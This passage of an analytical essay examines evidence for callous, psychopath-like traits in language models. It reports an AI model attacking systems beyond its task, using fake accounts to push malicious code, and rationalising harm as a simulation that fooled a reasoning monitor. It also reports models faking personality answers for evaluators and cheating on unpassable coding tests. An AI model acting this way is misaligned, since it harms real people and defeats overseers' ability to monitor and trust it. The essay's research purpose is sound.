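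The recklessness most resembles the weak restraint seen in disinhibition. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the researchers inserted a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task, but it stopped in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Disinhibited people similarly respond to their immediate situation. But they also tend to plan badly, whereas Mythos 5 was persistent and resourceful. A closer human parallel might be someone hired to test a company's locks who gets so absorbed in the job that he breaks into the building next door.

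Callousness explains the behaviour less well. A thoroughly callous hacker wouldn't need to believe that his victims were imaginary, because harming real people wouldn't bother him. People with some conscience have more need for such excuses. This is only modest evidence, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its actions, and training may have taught it to produce acceptable-sounding reasons.

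An unnamed research model, another of the models, showed some restraint by stopping its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. But when Anthropic reran it from that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57 per cent of cases and after 500 in about 6 per cent. If instead the same runs kept failing to stop, the attacks could go on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is more likely.

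The evidence on deceit is mixed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, compared with 13 per cent otherwise, which Anthropic considers a small effect. A separate incident looks more like manipulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. So the lack of concealment in the four earlier incidents doesn't mean the model was honest with everyone.

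These incidents don't look much like the behaviour of a successful psychopath, who would have avoided conspicuous offences during a test. They are evidence that capable models can lack restraint, but they are poor evidence about whether a callous model with good self-control exists, because such a model would not have caused any incidents.

### Would current methods detect a greater risk?

When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree about why newer models behave better. Possible explanations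 include better training and greater awareness of being tested.

Monitoring has similar weaknesses. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other safeguards, including filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, would have caught the incident.

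In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged it very unlikely that its models had severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about. It listed as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

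The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If they are right that limited ability is the main reason for the low risk, the low risk is little evidence that the models care about people, and the risk could rise as the models improve.

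## Do callousness and other antisocial tendencies come apart in language models?

Researchers have made language models much more callous without making them claim to be much worse at reading emotions. This suggests that callousness and cognitive empathy can vary separately, at least in the models' answers. It is unknown whether callousness can also vary separately from impulsiveness, because neither of the two main experiments measured impulsive behaviour in models. Both experiments also rely heavily on questionnaires written for people.

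### Training on questionnaire answers

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, first gave 318 people personality and empathy questionnaires, moral dilemmas, and games involving risk and deception. They then looked for similar patterns in seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They made eight altered versions of each model, 56 in all, by giving it a little extra training on answers to a personality questionnaire. Three versions were trained on the answers that an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give, one on all three sets of answers, and four "light" versions on the opposite answers.

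The table shows the average results for the three versions with a single target. The first five rows use a scale from 1 to 5. The fifth row measures affective empathy, and a low score means admitting to pleasure in other people's suffering.

| | Before training | Machiavellian version | Narcissistic version | Psychopathic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
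| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Cognitive empathy | 3.62 | 3.63 | 4.16 | 3.84 |
| No pleasure in others' suffering | 4.64 | 2.39 | 3.17 | 2.89 |
| Endorsed harm that did little good | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Lies told, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

Affective empathy fell sharply in the Machiavellian and psychopathic versions, while cognitive empathy stayed about the same. These versions also endorsed harm more than twice as often as before in the moral dilemmas, which the training had not directly covered.

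However, the training did not separate the three traits. Every dark version scored highest on Machiavellianism, whatever trait the researchers had aimed for, partly because the models started with higher scores on it. Psychopathy rose the most in all three versions (by 1.70, 1.20 and 1.42 points), and the Machiavellian version ended up with a higher psychopathy score than the psychopathic version. Lulla and colleagues suspect that safety training suppresses psychopathic answers in particular, so that a small intervention releases them. A simpler explanation is that each questionnaire taught the models to play a generally nasty character.

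OpenAI's usage rules may have contributed. They forced the researchers to drop 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements for four of the seven models, so the psychopathic versions of those models had fewer statements to learn from.

The scores also varied widely around the averages. For the psychopathic versions, scores for pleasure in others' suffering had an average of 2.89 and a standard deviation of 1.68. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is about 2.0, which would require every score to be either 1 or 5. So the training probably changed some models drastically and others hardly at all.

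There are two more reasons for caution. The researchers instructed the models to simulate personality profiles for psychological study, so the results may show how readily a model takes on a role rather than whether it has acquired a lasting disposition. The altered models also became worse at following ordinary instructions because they had become prone to giving very short answers, so they aren't examples of a system that is both callous and competent.

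Lulla and colleagues say that the models' behaviour closely mirrored the human results. This is fair for psychopathy. In people, lack of affective empathy was the main predictor of psychopathy scores, and the researchers' equation explained about half the variation in people it had not been fitted to. The parallel is much weaker for narcissism. The narcissistic models told the most lies, and lying was among the predictors of narcissism in people, but the equation for narcissism predicted new people's scores less accurately than guessing the average for everyone.

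### Amplifying features inside a model

Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 while it was running, without retraining it. They worked with features, which are patterns of activity that tend to appear with a particular idea and that researchers can strengthen or weaken. They picked three features that were more active when the model played a manipulative character than when it played a kind one. These seemed to concern manipulation, disregard for social expectations and acting without consequences.

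The researchers then gave the model 12 short scenarios about everyday temptations and scored its choices from 1 (decent) to 5 (antisocial). Amplifying all three features raised the average score from 1.38 to 2.15, but scores on the two scenarios about deception did not change. On the empathy questionnaire, callousness rose from 1.77 to 3.73, while cognitive empathy fell only from 3.92 to 3.50.

The paper gives the effect on the scenarios as Cohen's *d* of 10.62. That would be astonishing in a study of people. But the standard deviation behind it comes from five runs of the same model on the same questions, which were nearly identical:

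d = (2.15 − 1.38) / 0.073 ≈ 10.6

When the researchers simply instructed the model to be Machiavellian, *d* was 107. These figures mean the change was repeatable, not that it was enormous. A rise of 0.77 is about a fifth of the scale's range.

Four of the 12 scenarios account for roughly three-quarters of that rise. They involve reporting a colleague's mistake for personal advantage, letting a convenient misunderstanding stand, taking credit for a team's work, and retaliating after a public insult.

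The evidence from the moral dilemmas is less convincing. Amplifying the features raised endorsement of harm that did little good from 20 to 48 per cent, but weakening them also raised it, to 40 per cent. Perhaps changing the features in either direction disrupts the model's answers to these dilemmas. The scenarios don't have this problem, since weakening the features left the average almost unchanged, at 1.33.

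The best evidence that antisocial tendencies can change separately in this model comes from amplifying one feature at a time. Amplifying the manipulation feature made the model's choices more exploitative but no more aggressive or callous. Amplifying the feature for acting without consequences increased both retaliation and indifference to bullying. However, these shifts were small and were measured on a handful of questions in one model.

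Berg and Lulla also say that the features reinforce each other, because the combined effect on the scenarios exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Their own figures contradict this. The separate increases were 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32, which add up to 0.85, more than the combined 0.77. (A few individual answers did change only when all three features were amplified.)

### Did deception really stay the same?

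Berg and Lulla conclude that exploitation and deception may depend on different processes inside the model. They suggest that safety training has made deception especially hard to bring out.

Part of their evidence is a game in which one player knows what two options pay and advises another player who doesn't. The model gave the same advice in every condition, and also when the researchers told it that it was deeply Machiavellian and manipulated others for personal gain. That description should have changed the advice if the game measured deception. The model also kept recommending the second option after the researchers swapped the payoffs, so the game was probably measuring a habit of recommending the second option.

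The two deception scenarios are better evidence. In one, a colleague takes the blame for something the model did, and in the other, a seller hides a car's defect from a buyer. The model gave the most honest answer to both, with or without the amplified features. Its answers to these scenarios can change, because when told to be Machiavellian it averaged 4.83 over all 12 scenarios, or 58 of the 60 possible points, so the two deception scenarios must have scored at least 8 out of 10 between them. The features therefore seem to have had no effect on these two answers.

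Two answers are weak evidence, and the result also depends on what counts as deception. Letting a convenient misunderstanding stand is deceptive in the ordinary sense, because it means knowingly leaving someone with a false belief, but Berg and Lulla classed it as exploitation. The amplified model also came to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner, which is deceptive too, but they counted it among the moral dilemmas.

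In a similar game, however, Lulla and colleagues found that the psychopathic versions lied about half the time when they could gain by it, compared with a third before training. Retraining a model and amplifying a few features are different interventions, so both results can be right. But it is too early to conclude that callousness in language models generally leaves honesty intact.

### Reading emotions and claiming to share them

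Even without such interventions, language models can resemble people who understand others' feelings but don't share them. Williams and Rosman (*Heartificial Intelligence*, 2025) gave 11 models from 2024 or earlier several tests of cognitive empathy and one questionnaire about affective empathy. On a test of which emotion a situation would cause, GPT-4o got 80 per cent right, compared with 71 per cent for psychology students. On the affective questionnaire, GPT-4o scored 14 and students scored about 45.

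The cognitive results are somewhat less impressive than they sound. Three models got full marks on stories about white lies and double bluffs, but the human comparison groups for that test were children. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse than students at recognising emotions from pictures of eyes.

The affective result is the more doubtful one. GPT-4o was also one of the seven models Lulla and colleagues used, which averaged more than 4.5 out of 5 on both measures of affective empathy before any extra training. So models can seem very cold on one questionnaire and very warm on another. A model that denies having feelings will get much the same score as a person who doesn't care about anyone, although their answers mean different things.

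A clear advantage of Williams and Rosman's tests of cognitive empathy is that their questions have right answers. In both of the 2026 experiments, the researchers asked the altered models to rate their own understanding of emotions, so "intact" cognitive empathy means that the models still rated themselves as understanding people. A test like the one on which GPT-4o beat the students would show whether those ratings were accurate.

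### Answers that depend on the audience

People can lower their psychopathy scores when they want to make a good impression, and models' scores shift in a similar way. In *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026) gave seven models about 1,000 everyday situations for each Dark Triad trait and counted how often the models chose a response typical of that trait. They first told the models that their answers were private, then repeated the questions after telling them that the answers would be used to help decide whether they were suitable for a job at a psychological treatment centre.

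Most models gave fewer Machiavellian and narcissistic answers when they were supposedly applying for the job. All seven also gave fewer psychopathic answers, but several had started close to zero and could not drop much further. In another version, the answers were supposed to help a court decide whether someone was ready to return to society. The results for psychopathy were mixed in that version, and two models gave more psychopathic answers.

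Models do not always behave better when they are being assessed. Popa and colleagues also gave them a scenario in which they were being assessed for a senior job that involved decisions harmful to employees, and most models gave more Machiavellian and narcissistic answers. The models seem to have fitted their answers to the kind of person each employer wanted. When the researchers openly told them to appear ruthless, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models.

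The team used only one wording for each situation, so a particular phrase may have caused much of the difference. Still, a model's low psychopathy score is weak evidence of anything if a sentence about a job can change it.

### What do personality tests measure in a model?

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether language models' answers to a questionnaire predict their behaviour. The questionnaire had 300 statements about things that language models do, such as refusing requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every statement 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary responses.

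The models described themselves extremely consistently but mostly inaccurately, with an average correlation of only 0.09 between their self-descriptions and the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less cautious than the average model, while people rated it as much more cautious. Only wordiness had a sizable correlation (0.40), and even that was too uncertain to rule out zero. Because Contreras wrote the statements for models, questions about human life can't explain the mismatch. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a February 2026 study of 25 models, likewise found that self-descriptions poorly predicted choices in closely matched scenarios.

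Questions about a specific task can predict a model's behaviour better than questions about broad traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models either about broad personality traits or about what they intended to do in a particular task. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the specific answers correlated at about 0.40 with behaviour in tests of risk-taking, honesty and giving in to others' opinions, while the broad traits predicted almost nothing. But when the task came in a new conversation, the correlation for giving in to others' opinions disappeared. Some of the original correlation may therefore have arisen because the models stayed consistent with answers that were still in the conversation.

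Another approach is to check whether a model's answers form the same factors as people's. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers each from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a questionnaire that includes a scale called "Successful Psychopathy". The answers did not correlate well enough for a factor analysis, which the researchers took as a sign that they did not reflect an underlying trait.

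These models are now old, and the inference has a flaw. Factor analysis identifies traits from differences between respondents, so if GPT-4 had one fixed level of callousness, 400 runs of it would differ only by chance and no factor would appear. The result is a good reason not to treat repeated runs of one model as a population of people, but it doesn't show that the model has no stable tendencies.

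This most weakens the evidence from the empathy scores in the two experiments, because those scores are purely self-description. Berg and Lulla themselves found a gap between self-description and choices when they amplified features chosen by their labels, such as "narcissistic". The model described itself as darker, but its choices in the scenarios were no worse. The scenarios are closer to behaviour than a questionnaire is, but even there the model only rated what it would do.

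### The missing test of impulsiveness

Callous people tend to be impulsive too, but we can't tell from either experiment whether the two traits are linked in models. Lulla and colleagues measured risk-taking in people with a gambling task and a game in which each pump of a balloon earns money until it bursts. They didn't give either task to the models because both require feedback after every move. Their psychopathy training also mixed the two traits, since the questionnaire has statements about being impulsive and missing appointments as well as about being cold-hearted.

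Other researchers have since adapted such tests. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, an October 2026 study, gave the balloon game to a language model. Several teams have used a questionnaire about money now or later, which estimates how quickly a reward loses value with delay:

value now = amount / (1 + k × days)

A higher *k* means more impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, published in June 2026, reports a *k* of 0.0016 for both a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.013 for ordinary people. At those rates, $100 in a month is equivalent to about $95 today for the models and $72 for people.

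This patience may not be a stable trait. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, found that telling seven models they were under pressure raised *k* nearly threefold in a new conversation and more than twelvefold when the same sentence followed an earlier round of answers. A model has no use for money next month, so its choices may mostly reflect what it has learned about sensible answers.

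Ozer and Nti also tested models on 20 programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its attempts, although it had never chosen a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas. Two Claude models never cheated. Weak restraint could explain the cheating, but so could confusion about the task, since adding one sentence saying that the instructions took priority over the tests prevented cheating in all 280 further attempts.

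A proper test would measure both callousness and impulsivity in the same models. Researchers could train one version of a model only on callous answers and another only on impulsive ones, then measure concern for others, patience and willingness to stop when told in both versions. If the callous version stayed patient and obedient, that would show the two traits can occur separately. If it also became reckless, that might be because human writing so often portrays callous people as reckless.

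Comparing existing models would be less informative because there are too few of them. In people, the correlation between callousness and impulsiveness is usually 0.49. Finding the same correlation across 25 models would be compatible with a true value from about 0.12 to 0.74. Many of those models would also have learned from similar text or come from the same company, so they would count as fewer than 25 independent cases.
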